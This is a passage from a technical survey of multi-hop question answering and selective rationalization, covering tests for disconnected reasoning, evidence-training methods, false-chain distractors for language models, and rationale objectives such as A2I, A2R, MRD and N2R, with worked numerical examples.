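When the distractors are weak, an answer based on one paragraph is a lucky guess, but when some detail is redundant, one paragraph does support the answer, and penalizing the model for giving it discourages sound reasoning. HotpotQA's evidence labels don't distinguish between these cases.

Harder distractors helped only until the model was trained on them. Min and colleagues chose distractors that caused the single-paragraph model to make errors, which lowered its F1 to 46.84. Retraining it on similar distractors raised its F1 to 60.10.

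### Disconnected reasoning

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) named the fault disconnected reasoning in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* and devised a test for it that works on any model. For a question with two supporting facts, f₁ and f₂, in a document C, they run the model on C without f₁ and again on C without f₂. Neither run includes both facts, so the model cannot link them. If the more confident of the two answers is correct, the model didn't need to link the facts. For evidence selection, they pool the facts that the model picks in the two runs and compare them with f₁ and f₂. With more than two facts, they try every division into two groups and count the question as solvable by disconnected reasoning if the model succeeds with any division.

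For each question, the model's DiRe score is the lower of its scores on this test and on the original document. Subtracting the DiRe score from the ordinary score leaves the part that may come from combining facts. XLNet, a pretrained language model, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after the subtraction. A much simpler recurrent network had about as many points left, although its ordinary score was only 60.2. Most of the apparent progress between the two models was therefore in disconnected reasoning.

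The same weakness affects evidence selection. After training on the incomplete documents, XLNet reached an F1 of 91.2 for gold paragraphs and 75.7 for gold sentences. A selector can therefore closely match the annotators' choices while scoring each piece of evidence without the other, so a high evidence score does not show that the selector connects the two.

To make the shortcut less rewarding, Trivedi and colleagues turned each question into a group of three documents:

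1. The document without f₁, labelled insufficient.
2. The document without f₂, labelled insufficient.
3. The document with both facts but without one random irrelevant paragraph, labelled sufficient. (The removal keeps the lengths equal.)

A model scores zero on the question unless it judges all three correctly. In the Korea example, it would have to detect that the date of the war's end is missing. XLNet could reach 59.8 on the original answers by disconnected reasoning, but only 40.7 on the grouped version. The score of a variant that processes one paragraph at a time fell from 67.4 to 44.1. Grouping alone doesn't explain the drop, because scores barely changed on groups of three sufficient documents. Adversarial distractors were less effective than grouping. On a joint score for answers and evidence sentences, disconnected reasoning could still earn 47 points with the distractors, 36 with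 the groups and 33 with both.

These figures measure how far a model can get on each test without connecting facts, so they don't show that training on the groups makes a model connect facts in ordinary questions. The method also needs gold evidence. As Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge, their test is unfair to a model that supplies a missing fact from memory. A pretrained model may well have learned when the Second World War ended, in which case "Korea" might not be a guess.

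The same four researchers later built *MuSiQue* (2021), a dataset that composes its questions from single-fact questions and filters out many that allow disconnected reasoning. Disconnected reasoning reached an answer F1 of 37.8 on MuSiQue and 68.8 on HotpotQA, with 20,000 training questions from each. A second version of MuSiQue pairs every question with a copy whose document lacks a needed fact. A single-paragraph model's score falls from 35.7 to 2.3 when it has to judge both copies correctly.

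### Three kinds of incomplete passage

Lee and colleagues train a model to be less confident when evidence is missing. Their method, pseudo-evidentiality training, needs no sentence-level evidence labels, but it does use HotpotQA's labels for which two paragraphs are gold.

They call a passage evidence-negative if it contains the correct answer but not everything needed to justify it. They make three kinds:

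- **Answer sentence only:** the sentence about Korea's independence, with nothing else.
- **Answer sentence and irrelevant facts:** the same sentence joined to text from distractor paragraphs.
- **Partial evidence and irrelevant facts:** one whole gold paragraph joined to a distractor paragraph.

The method treats a correct answer from any of these inputs as a shortcut, but this assumption is wrong for questions like the one about Kaiser Ventures. The model also learns to answer from the two gold paragraphs together and to return "no answer" when given two distractor paragraphs.

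The opposite kind of passage, with all the evidence and little else, is harder to make. The gold paragraphs contain the evidence, but on average only 37% of their sentences are evidence. Lee and colleagues use the model itself to find the evidence sentences.

### Inserting and removing sentences

The search starts with a set E that holds only the sentence containing the answer. At each step, it gives every other sentence S in the passage D a score:

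score(S) = [ P(A | Q, E ∪ S) − P(A | Q, E) ] + [ P(A | Q, D) − P(A | Q, D ∖ (E ∪ S)) ]

P(A | Q, E) is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer A given the question Q and the text E. The first bracket is the gain from inserting S, and the second is the loss from removing S together with the sentences already chosen. The sentence with the highest score joins E. The search stops when the score is negative or after five steps, a limit based on the fact that 99% of HotpotQA questions need fewer than six evidence sentences.

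Suppose the Korea passage has two more sentences, one dating the end of the war to 1945 and one placing Korea between China and Japan. With made-up probabilities of 0.40 for "Korea" from the answer sentence alone and 0.90 from the whole passage, one step looks like this:

| Candidate | Probability after inserting it | Gain | Probability after removing it and the answer sentence | Loss | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
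| End of the war | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Location of Korea | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The search correctly adds the sentence about the war. But the location sentence has the higher removal score, only because it repeats the word "Korea". Each removal also takes out the answer sentence, so a model that copies its answer from the text can find it only if another remaining sentence repeats it. At the next step, the location sentence scores 0.95 and the search adds it too.

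The real sets were also too large, averaging 3.64 sentences compared with 2.38 in the gold evidence. They contained 87% of the gold sentences (recall), but only 61% of their sentences were gold (precision). Removing sentences still helped a good deal, since a search that only inserted them had 62% recall and 54% precision.

Because the search measures what the model depends on, the model's shortcuts affect which evidence the search finds. If the model already gave "Korea" a probability of 0.88 from the answer sentence alone, the sentence about the war could raise that probability very little. With a gain of 0.02, that sentence would score 0.72, and the location sentence would be chosen with a score of 0.90 despite having no gain. When Lee and colleagues ran the search on a model trained on single paragraphs, it recovered only 64% of the gold evidence. They therefore train for three epochs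 on the other passages, run the search, and train for three more epochs with the evidence it finds.

The search needs the correct answer, so it can label training documents but not explain answers to new questions. It also needs a sentence that contains the answer, so it can't handle a question like "Did the flood close the bridge?", because no sentence contains the word "yes".

### An output head that takes the shortcut

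The obvious penalty for unsupported confidence pushes the answer probabilities towards a uniform distribution on evidence-negative passages:

R = Σ KL( P(A | Q, D) ‖ uniform )

This penalty is zero when the model spreads its probability evenly over all possible answers. But the same network also processes the complete passage, which contains the same sentence about Korea. Training it to assign "Korea" a lower probability when the date is missing can also lower that probability when the date is present.

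Lee and colleagues instead add a second output head, a final layer that turns the network's internal representation into answer probabilities. The main head produces P, and the second, biased head produces P̂. On evidence-negative passages, the loss is

R̂ = CE(P̂, A) − λ KL( P̂ ‖ P )

The cross-entropy (CE) term trains the biased head to give the correct answer without the full evidence, and so to guess well. The KL term rewards the main head for disagreeing with that guess, while P̂ stays fixed. This is meant to steer the main head away from whatever supports guessing, while still allowing confident predictions when the evidence is complete.

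Suppose the biased head gives "Korea" a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. If the main head gives the same probabilities, the divergence is 0. If it gives each answer 0.5, the divergence is 0.37, and if it gives "Korea" only 0.1, the divergence is 1.76. The loss therefore keeps falling after the main head reaches an even split, and is lowest when the main head gives a wrong answer high probability. A small weight λ on the divergence may limit this effect. Lee and colleagues tried λ at 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and 0.01 worked best.

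*Counterfactual Variable Control for Robust and Interpretable Question Answering* uses a related design, in which extra branches learn to answer from incomplete input, such as input without the question. Only the main branch updates the layers that all the branches share. Lee and colleagues don't describe such a restriction, so training their biased head may also train the shared network to guess.

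They compared the models' confidence on gold evidence with their confidence on the answer sentence alone. The simple penalty lowered confidence on the answer sentence, and the feared drop in confidence on gold evidence was slight at most compared with the baseline. The biased head did better, raising confidence on gold evidence while lowering it on the answer sentence.

### Results on HotpotQA

New questions come with ten paragraphs and no indication of which two are gold. One version of the system scores every pair of paragraphs and answers from the pair most likely to contain an answer. The other trains a selector on the sentences found by the search, picks five sentences and answers from those. The baseline is Min and colleagues' design with RoBERTa in place of BERT. The answer F1 scores were:

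| Model | Text used for the answer | All questions | Challenge set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Single paragraph | 68.65 | 0.0 |
| Baseline | Pair of paragraphs | 62.01 | 30.07 |
| Lee and colleagues | Single paragraph | 32.61 | 19.81 |
| Lee and colleagues | Pair of paragraphs | 68.08 | 41.69 |
| Lee and colleagues | Five selected sentences | 70.21 | 44.57 |

The challenge set consists of the 1,653 development questions, out of 7,405, on which the single-paragraph baseline scored zero, so the selection guarantees that zero. The selection also puts the baseline at a disadvantage when it receives pairs of paragraphs, because another model trained the same way would make partly different mistakes and would probably score higher on these questions. The baseline had also trained only on single paragraphs, and its overall score fell when it received two. For both reasons, the gap between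 30.07 and 41.69 probably overstates the benefit of the evidence training.

Versions of the new system with parts left out are a fairer comparison. All of them answer from selected sentences:

| Version | All questions | Challenge set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 70.21 | 44.57 |
| Simple penalty instead of the biased head | 69.64 | 42.54 |
| Without the evidence found by the search | 68.51 | 40.78 |
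| Without that evidence or the evidence-negative passages | 66.42 | 40.75 |

By this comparison, the evidence training adds 3.8 points on both sets. On the challenge set, the evidence-negative passages added only 0.03 points until the model also trained on the evidence from the search. Penalizing unsupported answers therefore made the model better at the hard questions only when it also learned from well-supported answers.

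The clearest sign that the new model relies less on the shortcut is its single-paragraph score, which is 32.61 compared with the baseline's 68.65. But training directly encouraged this drop. Min and colleagues found that about a third of the questions they sorted could be answered from one paragraph regardless of the distractors, so some of the answers the new model lost were probably sound.

### Better answers, slightly worse evidence

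Replacing the simple penalty with the biased head raised answer F1 on the challenge set from 42.54 to 44.57. It also lowered the F1 of the evidence found by the search from 70.30 to 69.35, with precision and recall both falling slightly. These differences are small, and Lee and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary across repeated runs.

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to training the biased head, which fits the suspicion that this training teaches the shared network to guess. But the evidence score measures plausibility, so a search that faithfully included a sentence the answer partly depended on would lose points if annotators hadn't marked it.

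The sentences shown to a user would be less tidy than the search results. The trained selector's five sentences include 90% of the gold evidence, but only 46% of them are marked as gold evidence.

In *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, Guo, Gong and Lai (2022) train the model to account for one-paragraph shortcuts by replacing the rest of the document with unrelated text, or by corrupting some of a paragraph's words. At test time, they subtract a learned term meant to represent what the model would predict without combining facts. With BERT, the F1 obtainable through disconnected reasoning fell more on evidence sentences (from 64.1 to 54.6) than on answers (from 47.5 to 45.5), while ordinary answer F1 hardly changed (from 74.2 to 74.0). With another network, the answer F1 obtainable through disconnected reasoning rose from 44.5 to 48.3 after the training.

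### Language models and false chains

Large language models can answer such questions without training on the dataset, which might help them avoid its shortcuts. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) found that they mostly ignored misleading word overlap but had trouble with a complete false chain. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. GPT-4 correctly answered Adam Dawes, but switched to Jonathan Fields after the researchers added two invented paragraphs, one about a 1983 game from Atari and one about that game's 2003 remake. The paragraphs fit together and each matches part of the question, but Atari is the wrong developer. Such chains reduced F1 by up to 45% in relative terms.

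Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026), in *CRiT-QA*, combine false chains with altered facts. They report a model that correctly named the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace from a paragraph about the town of Greenfield, but could not say where he was born. Their dataset is meant to stop both this shortcut and answers from memory. They build it from MuSiQue in three steps:

1. A language model replaces each intermediate answer and the final answer with an invented one, so that Dismore might come from a fictional town in a fictional county.
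2. It rewrites the gold paragraphs to match.
3. For a question with N facts, it adds N false chains, each leaving the correct chain at a different fact. The false answers are of the same type as the true ones, so picking the only county in the text no longer works.

Yun and colleagues tested ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 44.27% of answers exactly right, compared with 59.08% on MuSiQue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 54.86% to 40.25% and GPT-4o from 47.66% to 39.59%. Questions with four facts were the hardest for every model. Separate tests on two models show where the losses came from:

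| Text supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original evidence | 59.08% | 34.96% |
| Altered evidence | 50.86% | 24.77% |
| Altered evidence and false chains | 47.74% | 19.30% |
| Question only | 0% | 0% |

Altering the facts lowered scores more than adding the false chains did. Gemini's 47.74% here does not match its 44.27% in the main comparison, although the setting appears to be the same. With the lower figure, the false chains reduced its score by 6.6 points instead of 3.1. The zeros in the last row show that the models could not recall the invented answers. But a language model wrote the altered paragraphs, and Yun and colleagues report no human score, so some of the loss may come from faulty passages rather than faulty reasoning. Exact matching also marks correct answers as wrong if they are worded differently.

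The newest models in the test date from 2025, so its scores are a poor guide to the strongest models at the end of 2026. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, 2026) reports more encouraging results for models that reason at length before answering. On MuSiQue and a second dataset, these models did as well with long, noisy documents as other models did with only the gold evidence.

*IterCOMP* (2026) found that GPT-4o, when asked, reliably judged a question unanswerable if some of the required facts were missing, much the same judgement that Trivedi and colleagues had demanded. But a model that can recognise missing evidence when asked may still answer without it when nobody asks. CRiT-QA cannot show whether this happens, because it always supplies the full evidence and scores only the final answer.

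## Changing the objective without environments or edited documents

The methods so far add something to the training data, such as environment labels, rewritten or inserted text, or labels for the gold paragraphs. Other methods need only the documents, questions and answers, and change the losses instead. Of these, QUASER is a question-answering method and the rest come from work on reviews.

### Reproducing the question

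In *QUASER*, Ghoshal, Iyer and colleagues (2022) require that a model be able to use the selected sentences to predict the answer, as usual, and also to reproduce the question. On four ERASER datasets, they report better agreement with annotators than earlier methods trained without evidence labels.

A simple loss that combines the two demands is

−log p(Y | Z, Q) − γ log p(Q | Z)

where Y is the answer, Z the rationale, Q the question and γ the weight of the second demand. The second term has an effect only if different documents come with different questions. If all 1,000 bridge documents have the same question, a model can reproduce it from any sentence at all. Beer reviews have this problem, since every review in a dataset shares one implicit question, such as how the beer smells.

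So suppose the bridge document belongs to a larger collection, with questions about roads, schools and trains, and contains two more sentences:

- *Confirmation:* A county spokesman confirmed the details.
- *Residents:* On Monday, residents asked whether the flood would close the bridge.

Spokesmen mostly confirm things that happened, so the confirmation sentence predicts "yes" for any question. The residents sentence repeats the question's words without settling it. With made-up probabilities for reproducing the question, the losses in bits are:

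| Sentence | Answer loss | Probability of the question | Question loss | Total, γ = 0.1 | Total, γ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | 0.47 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.64 | 2.21 |
| Schools | 0.47 | 0.02 | 5.64 | 1.03 | 6.11 |
| Confirmation | 0.47 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.13 | 7.11 |
| Residents | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 2.00 |

Any positive γ breaks the tie between the closure sentence and the two spurious ones. The confirmation sentence ranks last because it could belong to almost any question. But once γ exceeds about 0.72, the residents sentence ranks first, even though it contains no answer.

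A longer rationale creates a different problem, because separate sentences can meet the two demands. With a limit of two sentences and γ = 1, the residents sentence plus the school sentence scores about as well as the residents sentence plus the closure sentence. One sentence supplies the question and the other the answer, and the loss does not require them to be related.

Jia and Liang's distractors would also do well on the second demand, since they are altered copies of the question. Selectors already tend to pick sentences worded like the question. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) found that the sentences their models selected on MultiRC shared many words with the question and the candidate answer. When the model trained with evidence labels judged an answer false, the sentences it selected overlapped almost entirely with the question alone.

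Refuted claims are a harder case. The closure sentence is the right evidence against the claim "The bridge stayed open all week", but a model would have trouble recovering that claim from it. Requiring a system to reproduce the whole claim, as might happen on FEVER, therefore favours supporting evidence over refuting evidence.

### How a selector creates a correlation

Reproducing the question helps against sentences that were predictive before training began. A selector can also make a useless sentence predictive by choosing it more often for one answer than for the other. Liu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trace this to the predictor seeing only what a particular selector g picks. In the documents, a meaningless pattern T has P(Y | T) = P(Y), which is what the predictor should learn. It learns P(Y | T, g) instead, which can be quite different.

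Suppose every bridge document contains a sentence on the bridge's history and ends with the line "More news at noon." Both occur in all 1,000 documents, so the presence of either one carries no information. Now take a selector that always returns one of the two, and that happens at first to return the history sentence slightly more often when the answer is yes:

| Stage | History returned, yes / no | Closing line returned, yes / no | Share of yes for history | Information about the answer |
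| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 300 / 200 | 200 / 300 | 60% | 0.03 bits |
| Later | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Code based on all three clues | 486 / 14 | 14 / 486 | 97% | 0.82 bits |

The early imbalance arises by chance, but the predictor learns from it to lean towards yes when given the history sentence. The selector can then lower the loss by returning that sentence more consistently in yes documents, which strengthens the pattern for the predictor.

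In the last row, the selector takes the majority answer from the closure, detour and school sentences, which is right 97.2% of the time if their errors are independent. It then signals that answer by which of two irrelevant sentences it selects. The closure sentence carries only 0.53 bits about the answer, so with a limit of one sentence, this code scores higher under the MMI objective than the correct rationale, even if the data contains no spurious sentences.

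Liu and colleagues give a real example, which they admit they picked for effect. A reviewer described a beer as "murky, semi-opaque honey" with a low head, and the appearance label was positive. The selector returned only a full stop, and the predictor correctly predicted "positive" from it.

### An attacker and an instruction

Their remedy, A2I, adds a third network, the attacker. It selects text from the same document as the selector does, but its training rewards selections that make the predictor give the wrong answer. For two labels, the losses are

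attacker: H_c( 1 − Y, f_p(f_a(X)) )

selector and predictor: H_c( Y, f_p(f_g(X)) )

predictor only: H_c( [0.5, 0.5], f_p(f_a(X)) )

where H_c is cross-entropy and f_g, f_a and f_p are the selector, attacker and predictor. The last loss is the instruction, which trains the predictor to give both answers equal probability on whatever the attacker selects. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Update the selector and predictor on the answer loss, and the predictor also on the instruction.
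2. Hold both fixed and update the attacker.

With more than two labels, the attacker aims for a randomly chosen wrong label, and the instruction's target is equal probability for all labels.

The attacker can exploit a meaningless pattern because every document contains one. If the predictor has learned to answer yes when it sees the history sentence, the attacker can return that sentence from a document whose answer is no and get the wrong answer every time. If the predictor relies on the closure sentence, the attack mostly fails, because only 50 of the documents whose answer is no report that the flood closed the bridge, and those are the ones with out-of-date bulletins.

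The instruction's effect can be calculated for the bridge documents, assuming that the losses have equal weight and the attacker always finds the best sentence. Under the code in the table above, the selector passes the history sentence to the predictor from 486 yes documents and 14 no documents. The attacker passes it from all 500 no documents, with a target of one half. The best probability of yes is then (486 + 250) / 1,000 = 0.736.

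| What the selector does | Probability of yes, without → with the instruction | Answer loss in bits, without → with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns the closure sentence | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.48 |
| Sends a code based on three clues | 0.97 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.48 |
| Sends a code based on memorised labels | 1.00 → 0.75 | 0 → 0.42 |

The instruction removes the clue-based code's large advantage and leaves the closure sentence ahead by less than 0.01 bits. A selector that has memorised the training labels would still do better with a code than with the evidence.

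Liu and colleagues prove a related result about real evidence. If positive evidence occurs in a share P₁ of positive documents and a share P₂ of negative ones, the predictor settles on a probability of

1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

that it indicates a positive label. This is at least 0.75 whenever P₁ ≥ P₂, so the instruction cannot make the predictor disregard real evidence. But the same formula covers a perfect code, where the selector uses a pattern in every positive document and the attacker finds it in every negative one. There, too, the answer is 0.75. The guarantee protects good and bad signals alike, and the method's benefit comes from evidence being rarer than meaningless patterns in documents with the opposite label.

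The measurements are more encouraging than this arithmetic. On beer reviews, Liu and colleagues found that the attacker reversed the predictor's answer very often after ordinary training, but only about half the time with the instruction, which is close to chance. If a code had survived, the success rate would have stayed high, since a probability of 0.74 still yields the answer yes. However, these figures come from the attacker that took part in training, and a newly trained one might find patterns that the first one missed.

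A successful attack also doesn't prove that the pattern was meaningless. A reviewer may praise a beer's look and complain about its taste, and the attacker can select the complaint. Liu and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the predictor learns to treat remarks on the wrong aspect as neutral. In question answering, the attacker might select a distractor such as the landslide at Ashby, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

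The method fails to exclude the school sentence. In documents whose answer is "no", reports of shut schools are as common as reports of the closure, so the attacker finds both equally often and the instruction lowers both to 0.86.

### Results on beer and hotel reviews

None of the experiments involves questions. Liu and colleagues used three sets of beer reviews, in Lei and colleagues' filtered version, and three sets of hotel reviews. They added A2I to the basic selector and to folded rationalization (FR), an earlier remedy for codes in which the selector and predictor share one encoder. The F1 scores for agreement with annotated words, with about 10% of the text selected, were:

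| Reviews | Basic selector | With A2I | FR | FR with A2I |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer appearance | 48.8 | 57.8 | 50.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 | 66.6 | 64.2 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 | 62.0 | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |

Longer selections from the beer reviews gave gains too, between 0.9 and 7.6 points over the basic selector. FR with A2I outscored two other baselines in every setting: Inter_RAT, which adjusts for correlations in the data, and NIR, which injects noise into the rationale.

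Each of these text results comes from a single training run. Liu and colleagues argue that the number of datasets and lengths makes up for this, but another paper by the same group casts doubt on the size of the gains. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu and colleagues averaged five runs per system, with about 15% of the text selected:

| Reviews | Basic selector | A2I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beer appearance | 66.5 ± 2.1 | 67.1 ± 1.3 |
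| Beer aroma | 65.8 ± 10.4 | 67.6 ± 2.5 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 ± 1.4 | 47.1 ± 1.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 ± 0.8 | 36.5 ± 0.7 |

Here A2I adds between 0.3 and 1.8 points. Its clearest effect is on the spread of the aroma scores, which suggests that it mainly prevents the occasional bad run. That is useful, but the gains are much smaller than the 14 points for hotel service in the single-run table, which copied its hotel baselines from an earlier paper.

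Larger language models make the problem worse. FR scored only 26.4 on appearance, 34.8 on aroma and 30.9 on palate when BERT replaced a small recurrent network. A2I raised these scores to 33.6, 40.5 and 33.3, still far below the recurrent network's scores. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) also reports that using pretrained models in these designs generally produces poor rationales. This matters for question answering, where recurrent networks are no longer competitive.

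### Interlocking

A selector can also get stuck on a poor sentence even when it isn't encoding the answer in its choice of sentence. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) named this problem interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*.

Suppose the county now keeps its bulletins up to date, so that the closure sentence is right 98% of the time. A predictor trained on that sentence could reach a loss of 0.14 bits. But if the selector happens to start by picking the school sentence, the predictor trains only on school sentences, where its loss is 0.47 bits. On a closure sentence, which it has never processed, it may do no better than chance, a loss of 1 bit. The selector therefore gets a lower loss by continuing to pick the school sentence, and the predictor never learns to use the closure sentence.

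Yu and colleagues describe this as a game with two equilibria. In their illustration, both networks score −1 if they use the better sentence and −2 if they use the worse one. If their choices don't match, they score −10 or −20, so either network would lower its score by switching alone.

They also prove that the objective itself causes the problem. Let π be the selector's probabilities of choosing each sentence, and L\*(π) the loss with the best predictor for those probabilities. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is the average of its losses on the individual sentences, weighted by π, so it is linear in π. L\* is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. A concave function has its low points at the ends of its range, which here are always choosing the first sentence and always choosing the second, so gradient descent that starts near the wrong end can stay there.

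Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives the whole document, with each sentence weighted by the selector's probabilities (soft attention). This predictor keeps learning from sentences that the selector rarely picks. The losses are

rationale predictor: L_r + λ L_JS

selector and attention predictor: L_a + λ L_JS

L_r and L_a are the two predictors' answer losses, and L_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much their predictions differ. On its own, soft attention would tend to spread its weight over several sentences, because that gives the predictor more information. The divergence term pushes the attention towards weights that give the same answer whether the selection is soft or hard. After training, only the rationale predictor remains.

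To test this, Yu and colleagues caused interlocking on purpose in beer reviews. The first sentence of a review is usually about appearance, and it contained the evidence for aroma or palate in at most 0.5% of the annotated reviews. In one test they trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 epochs before ordinary training began. In the other they put a comma or full stop at the start of the review that matched the label 70%, 75% or 80% of the time. The F1 scores were:

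| Test | Aroma, basic | Aroma, A2R | Palate, basic | Palate, A2R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First sentences, 10 epochs | 61.5 | 69.2 | 5.5 | 45.5 |
| First sentences, 15 epochs | 49.3 | 51.7 | 1.3 | 27.7 |
| First sentences, 20 epochs | 11.0 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Punctuation, 70% | 63.4 | 69.0 | 47.3 | 50.1 |
| Punctuation, 75% | 52.3 | 60.5 | 0.6 | 47.9 |
| Punctuation, 80% | 3.4 | 53.2 | 0.6 | 43.5 |

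The punctuation results are the most relevant to spurious sentences. At all three rates, the punctuation is a less accurate predictor than the real evidence, so selecting the evidence scores better under the MMI objective. The basic selector still settled on the punctuation. A selector can therefore settle on a spurious sentence even when it isn't the best predictor. It may be enough that a network learns to use the sentence quickly.

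A2R failed completely in one case, on palate after 20 epochs. Soft attention alone also failed there, so Yu and colleagues suspect that the predictor had become too confident for gradients to correct. The basic selector chose the first sentence in all of those test reviews and still classified 75.6% of them correctly, presumably because opinions on different aspects of a beer tend to agree.

On ordinary beer reviews, A2R raised F1 from 65.9 to 70.0 for aroma and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but left appearance unchanged at about 73. This pattern fits the theory. During its first seven epochs, the basic selector chose the reviewer's overall verdict in more than a fifth of reviews for aroma and palate, but not for appearance. On film reviews, A2R raised F1 from 24.1 to 34.9. Yu and colleagues did not test question answering.

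### Replacing mutual information

A2I and A2R are still based on the idea that a good rationale is one that predicts the answer. Wei Liu's group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which developed A2I, has also proposed three criteria that do not rely on this idea.

*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (2023) looks for a rationale that leaves as little dependence as possible between the answer and the rest of the text. The group later found this inadequate because spurious text still scores better than noise and so competes with the evidence. In *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) make the same criticism of methods that add a penalty to MMI, such as INVRAT. If the penalty is small, a selector that starts on noise may still move to the spurious text, but a large penalty outweighs the difference between noise and evidence.

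Their own criterion, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), judges a rationale by what is left without it:

max D_KL( P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X₋Z) )

X₋Z is the document with the rationale removed. The divergence, averaged over documents, is how much information about the answer is lost by removing the rationale. Removing a spurious sentence should lose none, because the evidence is still in the document.

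This works in the bridge documents if annotators take the answer from the closure sentence itself, so that it is always right, while the detour and school sentences are right 90% of the time:

| Sentence | Information it carries (MMI) | Information lost without it (MRD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | 1 bit | 0.26 bits |
| Detour | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Schools | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| History | 0 bits | 0 bits |

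MRD scores the school sentence no higher than the history sentence, so it does not push a selector that starts by selecting noise toward the school sentence. A selection that acts as a code for the answer does not raise the score either, because it leaves all the evidence in the remaining text.

This result holds only when the evidence determines the answer. With the original counts, the closure sentence is wrong one time in ten, and the school sentence helps correct its errors. Removing the closure, detour or school sentence then loses 0.12 bits in each case, and the three tie again. Repetition is also a problem, and news articles and encyclopedia entries routinely repeat their main facts. If a headline also reports the closure, removing either sentence alone loses nothing, and MRD treats both as noise unless the selector can select them together.

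Liu and colleagues report that MRD improved agreement with annotators by up to 10.4% over recent variants of MMI on six datasets. The task was text classification, where the label usually follows from the marked text.

*Breaking Free from MMI* addresses a different weakness, the small reward for finding the rest of the evidence once the selector has part of it. Liu and colleagues took annotated evidence from beer reviews and replaced some of its words with random words from the same review. The predictor's accuracy improved little once more than about 60% of the words were genuine. The length (norm) of the vector by which the network represents the text kept growing, and grew faster towards the end. So their method, N2R, trains the selector to maximise that norm:

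selector: −log ‖Enc(Z)‖₂

predictor: H_c( Y, f_p(Z) )

Enc(Z) is the output of the final layer of the predictor's encoder. The reasoning comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network's weights respond strongly only in certain directions, so text with features the network has learned produces a longer vector than unfamiliar text does.

In the five-run comparison, N2R beat the basic selector on all four review datasets:

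| Reviews | MMI | N2R | Both objectives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

Combining the objectives works best, probably because MMI gives the stronger signal early in training and the norm does later. With BERT, N2R scored 49.9 on appearance and 57.6 on aroma, compared with 39.0 and 49.1 for the best earlier method. That makes it more promising than A2I for pretrained models. A reward for completeness would help most on questions whose evidence lies in several sentences, but the group has not tried N2R on them.

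But the norm measures what the network has learned to use, whether or not it is evidence. A predictor trained on school sentences will represent them with long vectors and the closure sentence, which it has never processed, with a short one. The norm could therefore push an interlocked selector to keep choosing school sentences even more strongly than the answer loss does.

### Correlations from the data and from training

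The experiment that compared a predictor trained on random fragments with one trained on full reviews suggests a way to tell whether a correlation comes from training or from the data. A predictor trained on full documents has never learned the selector's code, so its accuracy drops when it receives coded rationales. But it has learned about the schools and would answer well from the school sentence. A large gap between the two predictors therefore points to a correlation from training, while a small gap does not rule out a correlation in the data.

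The methods divide along similar lines. Judging by their objectives, they should correct these faults in the bridge documents:

| Method | School sentence that predicts the answer in the data | Code created by the selector | Better sentence that the predictor has not learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reproducing the question | Often | Only if the coded sentences are off the subject | No |
| A2I | No | Partly | No |
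| A2R | No | No | Usually |
| MRD | If the evidence settles the answer and appears once | Yes | Yes |
| N2R | No | No | No |

Only the objectives in the first and fourth rows offer any protection against the school sentence, and whether they work depends on the documents. Reproducing the question fails if the spurious sentence is about the question's subject, as the detour sentence nearly is, and MRD fails if the document repeats its evidence.

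## Training the selector on evidence verified by masking

Another approach starts with a model that can already answer the questions. Researchers mask parts of the document, see when the answer changes, and train a selector to pick the text the answer depends on. Lee and colleagues partly used this method to find evidence sentences. In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) bases the whole training target on masking and compares it with using the model's attention as the target, which takes less computation.

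Attention weights determine how much information a language model draws from each earlier position in a text. The model computes these weights anyway, so they are a convenient guide to which parts of the text matter. *SpotAttention* (Ahmad and Yun, 2026), for example, trains a selector to reproduce them so that the model can run faster by using only part of a long document. If the model answers from the selected text alone, that text is also a rationale for the answer.

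Allchin trains the answering model on whole documents and freezes it before training the selector, so the model can't adapt to the selector. The selector learns from fixed labels rather than from whether the answer was right. Training therefore doesn't reward the pair for developing the kind of code that A2I was meant to prevent.

### Necessary and sufficient blocks

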